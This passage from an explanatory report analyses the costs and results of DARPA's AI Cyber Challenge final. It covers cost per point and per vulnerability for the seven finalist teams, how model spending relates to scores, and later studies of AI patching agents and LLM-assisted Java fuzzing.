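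The $152 and a bug bounty also cover different costs, though the differences are not always in DARPA's favour. The $152 covers at most cloud computing and model calls in the scored round, and excludes the work of developing the systems. A bounty has to reward a researcher for time, skill and equipment, but it may be lower than the cost of the work. Researchers who find nothing are not paid, so the bounties a company pays can understate the total human effort behind its reports, whereas the teams' $359,000 includes their failed searches. Many bounties also pay only for the report, while the systems often supplied a patch.

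Difficulty is harder to compare. The organisers supplied working build tools and harnesses, and only flaws that a harness could reach counted. Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers on the right harnesses and triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The organisers made most of the flaws in Wireshark, Shadowsocks-libev and systemd easy to find because they wanted those challenges to test patching and handling duplicates. A few planted flaws were artificial backdoors marked with the word "flag", and a system could fix these by deleting them.

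The finalists' work was not trivial, but it does not match the top of DARPA's bounty range. The largest bounties usually pay for something like a working attack on a heavily defended product, while a PoV in the competition only had to cause a crash. Still, the finalists proved 22 planted flaws that the ordinary fuzzers missed, some of which required correctly formatted PDF files or inputs that satisfied mathematical conditions. They also found real flaws that nobody had planted.

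### The cost of checking

Neither the $152 nor the bounty includes the cost of checking a report and its patch, which someone has to do before a project can use them. *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026), from CNCF, a foundation that supports open-source cloud software, warns that a single low-impact report can take maintainers hours or days to evaluate. Some of these reports don't describe vulnerabilities, for example when an attacker would already need full control of the machine. At an assumed $100 per hour, an hour and a half of checking costs about as much as one of DARPA's successful tasks.

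Patches need particular care because a patch can stop the crash and pass the tests without properly fixing the flaw. Zhang and colleagues tested two patching agents on the planted flaws: Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and MultiRetrieval, a small agent built for security patches. Both received a working PoV and the crash report, so they did not have to find the flaws themselves.

| Agent | Flaws with a patch that passed automated checks | Rejected by reviewers | Share rejected | Model cost |
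|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 53 | 20 | 38% | $120 |
| MultiRetrieval | 57 | 26 | 46% | $222 |

One rejected patch for Shadowsocks-libev made part of the program's encoding code unreachable. Another, for systemd, stopped a crash but caused a memory leak. Others put a fixed limit on an endless loop instead of correcting the error that caused it.

Finding these problems took two person-weeks. At $100 per hour and 40 hours per week, the labour cost $8,000, about 23 times the $341 spent on models for the two agents. This ratio overstates the labour cost for an ordinary project, because two people reviewed each patch independently for research purposes. Still, a figure that covers only computing can leave out most of the cost of a patch that someone is willing to use.

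Checking patches was still slow in 2026. For Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026*, people reviewed all 630 agent-generated patches. This took so much effort that the team ran each configuration only once.

The real vulnerabilities from the final also needed checking. According to OpenSSF, a Linux Foundation group that works on open-source security, the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund chose the security company Ada Logics to submit verified issues to the projects. DARPA's description of the $152 figure doesn't suggest that the figure includes this work.

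Bounty programmes have the same problem, because companies must also sort through invalid and duplicate reports before they pay for a good one. The systems may have an advantage here, because a PoV lets a maintainer reproduce the crash by running a file, while a report written only in prose may take much longer to confirm. A person may still have to decide whether the crash matters.

### The best case for the comparison

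DARPA's argument does not depend entirely on the $152 figure. If all spending is divided by the strict count of 431 successes, a PoV, a patch and a bundle together cost about $2,500. This estimate is crude because it assumes every type of submission costs the same, but it is far below the largest bounties. It is also within the $600 to $4,000 estimate for an engineer's time, and it includes a tested patch.

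The $2,500 figure may even be too high for someone who uses one reliable system. Three of the seven finalists' systems stopped early, and every team's spending includes challenges on which its system found nothing. Because the finalists aimed for points rather than savings, the same systems might also have produced many of their results for less.

This evidence supports a narrower claim than DARPA's. For open-source programs that already had harnesses, the systems could find and patch some flaws at a running cost similar to a modest bounty or a few days' pay for a skilled worker. It does not show that the total cost, including human review of the results, would be a small fraction of either.

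DARPA's payments after the final resemble a bounty more closely than the $152 figure does. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency offered finalists up to $10,000 per project, from a pot of $1.4 million, for finding and fixing flaws in critical software. By the end of the programme in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects. The prizes came to about $3,600 per vulnerability if DARPA paid the maximum once for each of 30 projects, or about $16,900 if it paid out the whole pot. They were incentives rather than running costs, but they rewarded work with maintainers that the $152 leaves out.

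## Cost per point and cost per vulnerability

Soon after the final, Trail of Bits published a cost per point for all seven teams, dividing each team's spending on cloud computing and language models by its final score. Unlike DARPA's $152, each figure covers a single system, and repeat PoVs can't lower it because a second proof of the same flaw earned no extra points.

| Team | Total spend | Final score | Cost per point, as published |
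|---|---|---|---|
| Theori | $31,800 | 210.68 | $151 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 219.35 | $181 |
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 392.76 | $263 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | 105.03 | $379 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | 135.89 | $425 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | 153.70 | $490 |
| Lacrosse | $7,200 (should be about $7,700) | 9.59 | $751 (should be about $806) |

The scores are the exact ones from Carney's slides, and dividing each team's total spending by its score reproduces every published cost per point to within a dollar. Only Lacrosse's figure needs correcting, because its total contains an addition error. The correct total, $7,731, gives $806 per point. Zhang and colleagues instead publish points per $1,000, and their 1.25 for Lacrosse equals $800 per point. Lacrosse ranks last with either figure.

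### What a point rewards

The seven teams scored 1,227 points in total. Zhang and colleagues attribute 42% of the points to patches, 29% to PoVs, 26% to bundles and 3% to SARIF assessments. Most bundle points were awarded for correctly linking a PoV with a patch, both of which had already scored. Leaving bundles out raises every team's cost per point but does not change the teams' ranking on that measure.

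A team's cost per point could also be high without extra spending, because late answers earned fewer points and inaccurate ones reduced the score. Before the accuracy multiplier, Theori's cost per point was $140 rather than $151, and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain's was $451 rather than $490. Cost per point is a fair way to compare how cheaply the teams scored in this competition. It is less useful to someone who wants software repaired, who may not care whether a patch arrives after one hour or five.

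Theori's $151 per point and DARPA's $152 per successful task measure different things, though Semiconductor Engineering gives them in consecutive sentences. Theori's figure is one team's cost per point, while DARPA's is an average across seven teams of the cost per submission, which could be worth anything from half a point to seven. All seven teams together spent about $293 per point, compared with Theori's $151, and Theori spent about $418 per correct submission, compared with the seven-team average of $152.

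### Cost per vulnerability for each team

None of the sources gives a dollar cost per vulnerability for any team. The figures below are Zhang and colleagues' spending totals divided by each team's counts of accurate PoVs and scoring patches.

| Team | Spend ÷ found | Cost per vulnerability found | Spend ÷ scoring patches | Cost per vulnerability patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theori | $31,800 ÷ 34 | $940 | $31,800 ÷ 20 | $1,600 |
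| Trail of Bits | $39,600 ÷ 28 | $1,400 | $39,600 ÷ 19 | $2,100 |
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 ÷ 43 | $2,400 | $103,300 ÷ 31 | $3,300 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 ÷ 28 | $2,100 | $57,800 ÷ 11 | $5,300 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 ÷ 28 | $2,700 | $75,400 ÷ 14 | $5,400 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 ÷ 1 | $7,800 | $7,800 ÷ 1 | $7,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 ÷ 41 | $970 | $39,800 ÷ 3 | $13,300 |

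The two costs in a row can't be added together because each divides the team's total spending by the number of one kind of result. Theori's $940 and $1,600, for example, both come from the same $31,800.

Theori is cheapest per point, per vulnerability found and per vulnerability patched, but the order of the other teams depends on the measure. Team Atlanta is third cheapest per point and per vulnerability patched, and fifth per vulnerability found. It earned 78% of its points from patches and bundles, so it does better on the measures that count patches.

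42-b3yond-6ug's rank changes the most depending on the measure. It is fourth in cost per point, second in cost per vulnerability found and last in cost per vulnerability patched. Its system, BugBuster, found almost as many vulnerabilities as Atlantis for 39% of the money, but only three of its patches scored, mainly because of the bug in its submission code.

The $13,300 per patch therefore reflects a software fault more than the cost of repairing vulnerabilities. The other teams, excluding Lacrosse, had between 39 scoring patches (Shellphish) and 72 (Team Atlanta) for every 100 vulnerabilities they found. At those rates, BugBuster would have had 16 to 30 patches, at roughly $1,300 to $2,500 each if its bill had stayed the same. That assumption is reasonable if the bill already included the cost of writing patches that the system then failed to submit. With so few patches, even one more would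 have cut the figure from $13,300 to about $10,000.

Lacrosse's $7,800 tells a reader even less. It is simply the team's whole bill, and a second find would have halved it.

The finds include both planted and real-world flaws. Zhang and colleagues' flaw-by-flaw chart lists 33 planted vulnerabilities and 10 real-world ones for Team Atlanta, matching the total of 43 in the table. It also confirms that Lacrosse's only find was a real-world flaw. Counting only planted flaws would raise Team Atlanta's cost per find from $2,400 to about $3,100, and Lacrosse would have no cost per find because it would have no finds. Readers who consider out-of-memory crashes ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities might prefer a figure closer to $3,100 for Team Atlanta.

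### The "Thrifty" award

At the award ceremony, Carney gave Theori the "Thrifty" award for spending the least per vulnerability patched. DARPA must have worked out this cost for every team, but the slides do not give the amounts. The calculated figures agree with the award, with Theori at about $1,600 and Trail of Bits next at about $2,100.

The spending figures match DARPA's ranking of Theori first only if both cloud and model spending are counted. On model spending alone, Shellphish would have ranked well ahead, at about $260 per scoring patch against Theori's $575. On cloud spending alone, Trail of Bits would have ranked slightly ahead, at $970 against Theori's $1,015. DARPA therefore almost certainly included cloud computing in this calculation, which makes it a little more likely that the $152 figure includes it too.

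The margin over Trail of Bits is less secure than it looks, because a scoring patch could repair more than one flaw. Zhang and colleagues' chart marks 34 flaws as patched by Team Atlanta, 25 by Trail of Bits and 20 by Theori, compared with 31, 19 and 20 scoring patches. Dividing by flaws repaired gives:

Trail of Bits: $39,600 ÷ 25 ≈ $1,584

Theori: $31,800 ÷ 20 = $1,590

Team Atlanta: $103,300 ÷ 34 ≈ $3,038

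The $6 difference between the first two could come from rounding in the spending figures. Theori spent the least per scoring patch but tied with Trail of Bits on cost per vulnerability fixed. Cost per vulnerability is probably the better measure for an owner of the software, since a single patch can fix five overflows.

Theori also kept its cloud bill low for a system that searched so much code. Tyler Nighswander, who led the team, told reporters that language models powered most of its methods, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Cloud computing still made up 64% of Theori's spending.

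### The cost to the whole field

DARPA published the total spending and the number of distinct planted vulnerabilities that the seven systems found and patched. Dividing one by the other gives a much higher cost:

$359,000 ÷ 54 found ≈ $6,600

$359,000 ÷ 43 patched ≈ $8,300

Both figures are well above the cost for any of the three prize winners, mainly because all seven systems searched the same software. Their 203 finds covered only about 79 distinct vulnerabilities, so the field paid to find each one about 2.6 times on average. Each team's own calculation counts a shared flaw as a full result for that team, while the calculation for the field counts it once and includes all seven teams' spending.

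| What the $359,000 is divided by | Number | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| All teams' finds, repeats included | 203 | $1,800 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities found, planted and real-world | 79 | $4,500 |
| Distinct planted vulnerabilities found | 54 | $6,600 |
| All teams' scoring patches, repeats included | 99 | $3,600 |
| Distinct vulnerabilities patched, planted and real-world | 55 | $6,500 |
| Distinct planted vulnerabilities patched | 43 | $8,300 |

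The $6,600 and $8,300 figures are also too high as average costs because they don't count the real-world flaws. Including those flaws lowers the cost per flaw found to about $4,500, although the number of real-world flaws is still unsettled. With DARPA's August count of 18, the cost would be $5,000. OpenSSF reports that Ada Logics reproduced and confirmed 27 issues, which would make it $4,400.

A single team's cost is the better guide to the cost of running one system, while the cost for the whole field is closer to that of getting all seven teams' combined coverage. Team Atlanta alone found 43 of the 79 distinct flaws, at $2,400 each. The other six teams spent about $252,000 and added 36, or $7,000 for each extra flaw. A well-chosen second system might have added many of those 36 for much less than the six teams spent together.

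The extra searches found flaws that the best single system missed. One planted flaw, in the video decoder dav1d, was an integer overflow that caused a visible crash only with one sanitizer. Several teams had included that sanitizer, but Zhang and colleagues report that only Buttercup handled the flaw correctly. Trail of Bits spent $39,600 to find this flaw and 27 others, while all the finalists together spent $359,000 to find the full 54.

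### Why the bills can't be split

Separate figures for the cost of finding a flaw and the added cost of repairing it would be more useful, but they cannot be calculated from the published data. Each team had one Azure bill for the round, and the organisers broke down model spending by supplier, not by task.

Some work serves both finding and patching vulnerabilities, so even with a detailed bill, dividing its cost between the two would be an accounting choice. Zhang and colleagues describe RoboDuck as built entirely around possible bugs, so the same analysis could lead to a PoV, a patch, a SARIF verdict or a bundle. Lacrosse's system used failed patches to improve its analysis of the vulnerability. Several systems tested each patch against many PoVs, so the cost of finding extra crashes by fuzzing was also part of the cost of checking patches.

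Subtracting one column of the earlier table from the other does not give the cost of patching. Theori's two figures differ by about $650 only because one divides the total by 20 and the other divides it by 34. The difference would be the same whether patching accounted for none of the total or most of it.

Team Atlanta is best placed to break down at least its model spending by module, because each Atlantis module had its own key. But the amounts for each module are not public, and splitting the actual bill according to the planned shares would assume that every module underspent by the same proportion.

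Zhang and colleagues' laboratory tests allow separate cost estimates for finding and patching flaws, though under much easier conditions. Their ordinary fuzzers triggered 34 of the planted flaws in 8,906 core-hours, which would cost about $615, or $18 per flaw, at the price implied by Atlantis's plan. Claude Code correctly repaired 33 flaws for $120 in model charges, or about $3.60 each, and MultiRetrieval repaired 31 for $222, or about $7.20 each. These patching figures exclude the cost of human review and of the machines that built and tested the software.

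Six of the seven teams spent about 50 to 150 times as much per flaw found as the tests did, and every team spent more than 200 times as much per flaw patched. The main reason is that the tests began with information that the competing systems had to pay to find. The agents in the tests were told which of the final's 301 harnesses led to a planted flaw, and the patching agents were also given a working PoV. The tests also succeeded on only about half of the flaws, probably the easier half. They suggest that most of a team's spending went to failed attempts and to searching where there was little to find, but they can't show how much.

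The cost of finding planted flaws is just as hard to separate from the cost of finding real-world ones. The systems searched for both at once, with the same fuzzers and models, and could not reliably tell which kind they had found. Dividing the full $359,000 by the 25 real-world flaws gives about $14,400 each, but that figure includes the cost of finding the planted flaws.

Seven of the full scans had no planted flaws, so spending on them could only have found real-world ones. Spending by challenge is not public, but if each of the 48 scored challenges had cost the same, these seven would have cost about $52,000 in total. Zhang and colleagues list only two real-world flaws found in them, a stack overflow in healthcare-data-harmonization and an out-of-memory crash in HertzBeat, which works out to about $26,000 each. The other 23 were found in challenges that also had planted flaws, at little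 or no extra cost if the systems would have done the same searching anyway. The cost of a real-world flaw could therefore be close to nothing or tens of thousands of dollars, depending on how much of the search spending is attributed to it.

The telemetry might narrow this range when DARPA releases it, at least for model costs. RoboDuck's records, for instance, link model activity to particular challenges. But Zhang and colleagues say that the organisers designed the telemetry for live monitoring and scoring, and that its logs can't be used to reliably determine why a system failed on a given flaw. Future competitions could avoid the problem by having each system label every model call and machine with its challenge and job.

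## Whether more spending bought better results

Teams that spent more on language models generally finished higher. After the final, Trail of Bits called this spending "money well-spent", noting that the top two teams had spent the most on model queries. Spending on cloud computing was much less closely related to final rank. But seven teams are a small sample, and several lost points to software faults that had little to do with money.

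### Ranking the teams

A rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. The calculation squares the difference between each team's two ranks.

| Team | Rank by score | Rank by LLM spend | Squared difference | Rank by Azure spend | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
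| Trail of Bits | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 16 |
| Theori | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Shellphish | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Lacrosse | 7 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 32 |

For n teams, the correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

LLM spend: 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ 336 ≈ 0.96

Azure spend: 1 − (6 × 32) ÷ 336 ≈ 0.43

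Ranking the teams by model spending gives the same order as ranking them by score, except that Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain, whose bills differed by $700, swap places. If model spending and score were unrelated, the rankings would match at least this closely about once in 720 times. A correlation of 0.43 or more would occur about once in six times.

The Azure correlation also depends heavily on the teams with the largest and smallest cloud bills. Team Atlanta had the largest and won, while Lacrosse had the smallest and came last. Among the other five teams, the correlation is −0.6, so those with larger cloud bills tended to score lower. The correlation for model spending among the same five is 0.9.

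### Other explanations

The pattern in model spending is unlikely to be due to chance, but the teams also differed in many other ways. For example, some systems ran longer than others, which gave them more time both to spend money and to score. According to Zhang and colleagues, Team Atlanta built most of its lead in the later phases, after Buttercup and RoboDuck had stopped.

The Java results suggest that the early stoppages do not explain the whole pattern. All but one of the planted Java flaws appeared in the first two phases, when most of the systems were still running. On Java points alone, before accuracy penalties, Theori moves up to second place with 106.3, behind Team Atlanta's 122.1 and ahead of Trail of Bits' 63.8. The correlation between Java points and model spending is still 0.89. This check is imperfect because the spending figures cover the whole round and both languages.

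Better results could also have caused higher spending. Most systems began work on a patch once they had a PoV, so each new find led to more model calls. A system that was good at finding flaws would then have had a larger model bill, even if the extra calls contributed little to its score. If this were the main explanation, model spending should rise with the number of vulnerabilities each team found.

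| Result | Correlation with LLM spend | Correlation with Azure spend |
|---|---|---|
| Final score | 0.96 | 0.43 |
| Scoring patches | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Vulnerabilities found | 0.44 | 0.59 |

Model spending correlates much more strongly with patches than with vulnerabilities found. The weak correlation with vulnerabilities found is largely due to 42-b3yond-6ug, which found 41 with only $1,100 of model calls. Without that team, the correlation rises to 0.70, so it remains plausible that finding more vulnerabilities raised spending somewhat by giving teams more to patch. This effect probably explains only a small part of the largest bill, Team Atlanta's, because the team had planned to use only a quarter of its model budget for patching.

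Shellphish's case provides some evidence that model spending affected scores. Its spending was low because of the error in its budget settings, not because it lacked flaws to work on. Zhang and colleagues list this error among the reasons finalists missed flaws that simple tools could handle. It is unknown how many points Shellphish lost because of it.

None of this means that a larger budget would have raised the scores, since every team left model money unspent.

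### Two teams with the same total

Trail of Bits and 42-b3yond-6ug spent almost the same amount in total but divided it very differently. All points below except the final scores are from before the accuracy multiplier was applied.

| | Trail of Bits | 42-b3yond-6ug |
|---|---|---|
| LLM spend | $21,100 | $1,100 |
| Azure spend | $18,500 | $38,700 |
| Total spend | $39,600 | $39,800 |
| Vulnerabilities found | 28 | 41 |
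| Points for PoVs | 52.4 | 70.1 |
| Points for patches | 100.9 | 14.2 |
| Points for SARIF assessments | 1.0 | 9.7 |
| Points for bundles | 65.1 | 11.0 |
| Final score | 219.35 | 105.03 |

Trail of Bits scored more than twice as many points as 42-b3yond-6ug for the same money, but its whole lead came from patches and bundles. 42-b3yond-6ug, which spent 97% of its money on cloud computing, earned a third more points for proofs of vulnerability (PoVs). The comparison is therefore weaker support for spending on models than it appears from the total scores.

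Without the bug in its patch submission code, 42-b3yond-6ug might have had 16 to 30 scoring patches instead of three. Its scoring patches earned an average of 4.7 points each, and its bundles averaged 2.8. At those values, the missing patches and their bundles would have raised its score to between about 200 and 310 points, placing it between second and fourth.

The correlation between model spending and score would then have been between 0.61 and 0.82, instead of 0.96. Much of the near-perfect correlation therefore came from one team's software fault. Trail of Bits also lost points because Buttercup stopped early, so the comparison does not show which way of dividing $40,000 was better. It does suggest that a team could find many flaws with conventional fuzzing and very little model spending.

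### What ordinary fuzzing found

A better way to judge what the language models added is to test simple tools on the same flaws. Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary fuzzers from Atlantis that shared useful inputs with each other but used no language models. In 8,906 CPU-hours, the fuzzers triggered 34 of the 63 planted flaws.

They found 30 of 40 flaws in C but only 4 of 23 in Java. Java programs often need inputs with a complicated structure, such as valid XML, and OSS-Fuzz supplied poorer sample inputs for them. The Java flaws also included many timeouts and memory failures, which fuzzers are poorly suited to finding.

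The seven finalists together found 32 of the 34 flaws that the fuzzers could find and 22 of the 29 that the fuzzers could not. Fifteen of those 22 were in delta scans, where a model could read the changed code and target it. Zhang and colleagues cite FuzzingBrain as clear evidence that language models made the difference, because it added only language-model searches to ordinary parallel fuzzing, yet found several flaws that the fuzzers had missed. This is better evidence for the value of models than the correlation, because it links particular finds to a particular technique.

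### What simple patching agents fixed

The two patching agents in the same tests, Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, both used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released four months before the final. MultiRetrieval, one of the eight patching agents in Atlantis, searches the code, writes a patch, tests it and tries again, without a separate step to work out the cause of the flaw. Each agent had three runs at every flaw, and a flaw counted as patched if at least one run produced a patch that passed both the automated checks and human review.

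Claude Code patched 33 flaws at about $3.60 each in model charges, and MultiRetrieval patched 31 at about $7.20 each. These figures cover all three runs on every flaw, including the failures. A single run averaged $0.63 with Claude Code and $1.17 with MultiRetrieval. At $1.17 a run, trying once to patch each of the 41 flaws that 42-b3yond-6ug found would have cost about $48, so the team's $1,100 model bill may have been enough to pay for a competitive number of patches.

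The agents started with a working PoV for every flaw. They also did not have to divide their time and machines among dozens of challenges or work out which crashes had the same cause.

The two agents together fixed 36 different flaws. Adding the estimated $8,000 for the reviewers' time gives a much higher cost for each:

($341 + $8,000) ÷ 36 ≈ $232 per flaw

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system applying these simple techniques reliably under real competition conditions would have finished in the top three. Nobody has built and entered such a system, so this is an estimate, but it fits the detailed results. The agents fixed nine flaws that no finalist fixed, mostly because the finalists' systems had never triggered the flaw, had too many crashes to deal with at once, or had stopped working. The finalists fixed 16 that the agents did not. Many teams could have gained more points from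 reliable engineering than from a larger budget.

### Newer models and more attempts

In February 2026, Team Atlanta repeated the patching test on the same 63 flaws with ten combinations of newer models and coding agents. The best combinations correctly patched about 45 flaws and the weakest about 36, compared with 33 for Claude Code in the earlier test. The real improvement is probably larger, because each new combination had only one run, while the earlier result combined three. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent. Team Atlanta did not publish the costs, so the test does not show whether the better patches also cost more.

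The team also tried generating several candidate patches and having a model choose the best one. Three candidates gave the best results on average. Adding more increased the cost proportionally but did not reliably improve the results.

*PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), another study by members of Team Atlanta, found a similar limit. The researchers ran five patching agents five times each on 92 planted flaws from the competition's challenges. The two best agents each produced patches that passed the automated checks for 84 flaws. All five agents together reached 87, so 20 extra runs per flaw added only three. The researchers recommend a system that starts with a few agents and uses the others only if those fail. Its first-choice agent produced 91% of the successful patches.

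MultiRetrieval, one of those two best agents, scored 84 out of 92, compared with 31 out of 63 in Zhang and colleagues' earlier test. Most of the difference comes from human review. In the earlier test, its patches passed the automated checks for 57 of 63 flaws, almost the same rate, but reviewers then rejected 26 of those 57. If they had rejected the same share of the 84, about 46 would have remained.

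### More processors or more agents

Team Atlanta's Java fuzzing experiment is the most direct test of whether more computing finds more flaws. Fleischer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assembled 54 known flaws in 22 open-source Java projects for *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery*. Twenty came from AIxCC challenges, 19 were based on publicly recorded vulnerabilities, and the researchers planted the other 15 themselves.

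Jazzer, a standard Java fuzzer, first ran on three cores per harness for 12 hours. It triggered eight flaws, at a cost of about $98 at Amazon's cloud prices. It then ran on 50 cores per harness for 24 hours, a total of 63,600 CPU-hours. This cost about $3,264, and Jazzer again triggered eight flaws.

The extra computing helped Jazzer reach the vulnerable code for 29 flaws instead of 26, but Jazzer could not trigger a crash for any of the additional three. Half of the targets had reached 95% of their maximum code coverage within 15 minutes. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes the problem as a "semantic gap", meaning that the fuzzer had plenty of processors but could not determine what kind of input the program expected.

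The researchers then added language-model agents to the three-core setup. Their system, Gondar, grew out of part of Atlantis. It first lists all the program's sinks, which are calls to sensitive operations such as opening a file or running a system command. It then discards those that look harmless. One agent reads the code between the harness and a sink and writes inputs meant to reach the sink. A second agent tries to turn the inputs that do reach it into working exploits. The fuzzer runs at the same time and exchanges inputs with the agents.

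The table shows how many flaws Gondar triggered with three of the seven models tested. The last column shows the extra cost per extra flaw, compared with the row above.

| Setup | Total cost | Flaws triggered | Cost per extra flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jazzer alone, 3 cores for 12 hours | $98 | 8 | – |
| Gondar with GPT-OSS-120B | $148 | 29 | $2.40 |
| Gondar with GLM-5 | $392 | 35 | $41 |
| Gondar with Gemini 2.5 Pro | $3,051 | 41 | $443 |

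Spending on models clearly improved results, but most of the improvement came early. The first $50 spent on a cheap open-weight model yielded 21 more flaws, while the last $2,659 yielded six. The large Jazzer run cost more than any of these and did not improve the results.

Results also depended on how the system used the model. The researchers tested a simple agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and told it where each flaw was. It triggered 16 flaws, while Gondar triggered 41 with the same model, even though it had to find the locations itself. With GPT-5, Gondar's agents and fuzzer together triggered seven flaws that neither had found separately.

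The team that ran this experiment built both Gondar and the collection of flaws, which contains only the kinds of flaw that Gondar looks for. The reviewers who accepted the paper noted that the best results relied on expensive models and that the comparison left out some stronger rival fuzzers. The finding that extra processors are useless may not apply to C, where ordinary fuzzers found three quarters of the flaws planted for the final. The Java result does agree with the final. Jazzer triggered 15% of the flaws in this experiment, and the ordinary fuzzers in Zhang and colleagues' test found 17% of the planted Java flaws.

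### Running costs after the competition

Fleischer and colleagues also report what Gondar cost to run, which is useful to anyone considering a descendant of a finalist's system. With GPT-5, it cost $2,429 for 22 projects, or about $110 per project. Language models accounted for 96% of this, compared with 22% of the teams' spending in the final.

The cost per project varied widely around the average. Apache Tika, which extracts text from documents, cost $828 in model calls, and the automation server Jenkins cost $248. Several small projects cost less than a dollar. The cost depends mainly on how many suspicious calls in the code, or sinks, the agents have to investigate, and most of these reveal no flaw. In the GPT-5 run, Gondar kept 383 sinks for investigation, of which only 52 were known to be vulnerable. Gondar reports a flaw only after triggering it, so these false leads do not become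 false reports, but the user still pays for the model calls.

With GLM-5, the average falls to about $18 per project, for 35 flaws instead of 37. Fleischer and colleagues suggest that a project could save more by checking only the sinks affected by each code change. All these costs assume the project already has suitable harnesses. For the 19 flaws based on public records, the researchers had to build the harnesses themselves.

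These costs come from a test on real software in which every project contained at least one known flaw. A maintainer who runs Gondar on a project with no flaws would still pay for the search. Gondar has since found a previously unknown vulnerability in a widely used Java database, and the database's maintainer confirmed it, but the published costs do not include that search.

According to Virtualization Review's *aixcc find and fix flaws in software automatically* (2025), Trail of Bits designed Buttercup to be cheap enough for open-source projects to run. Trail of Bits says the released version runs on a laptop, which would remove most of the cloud bill, but its announcement does not include estimates of what the model calls would cost or how many flaws such a small setup would find.
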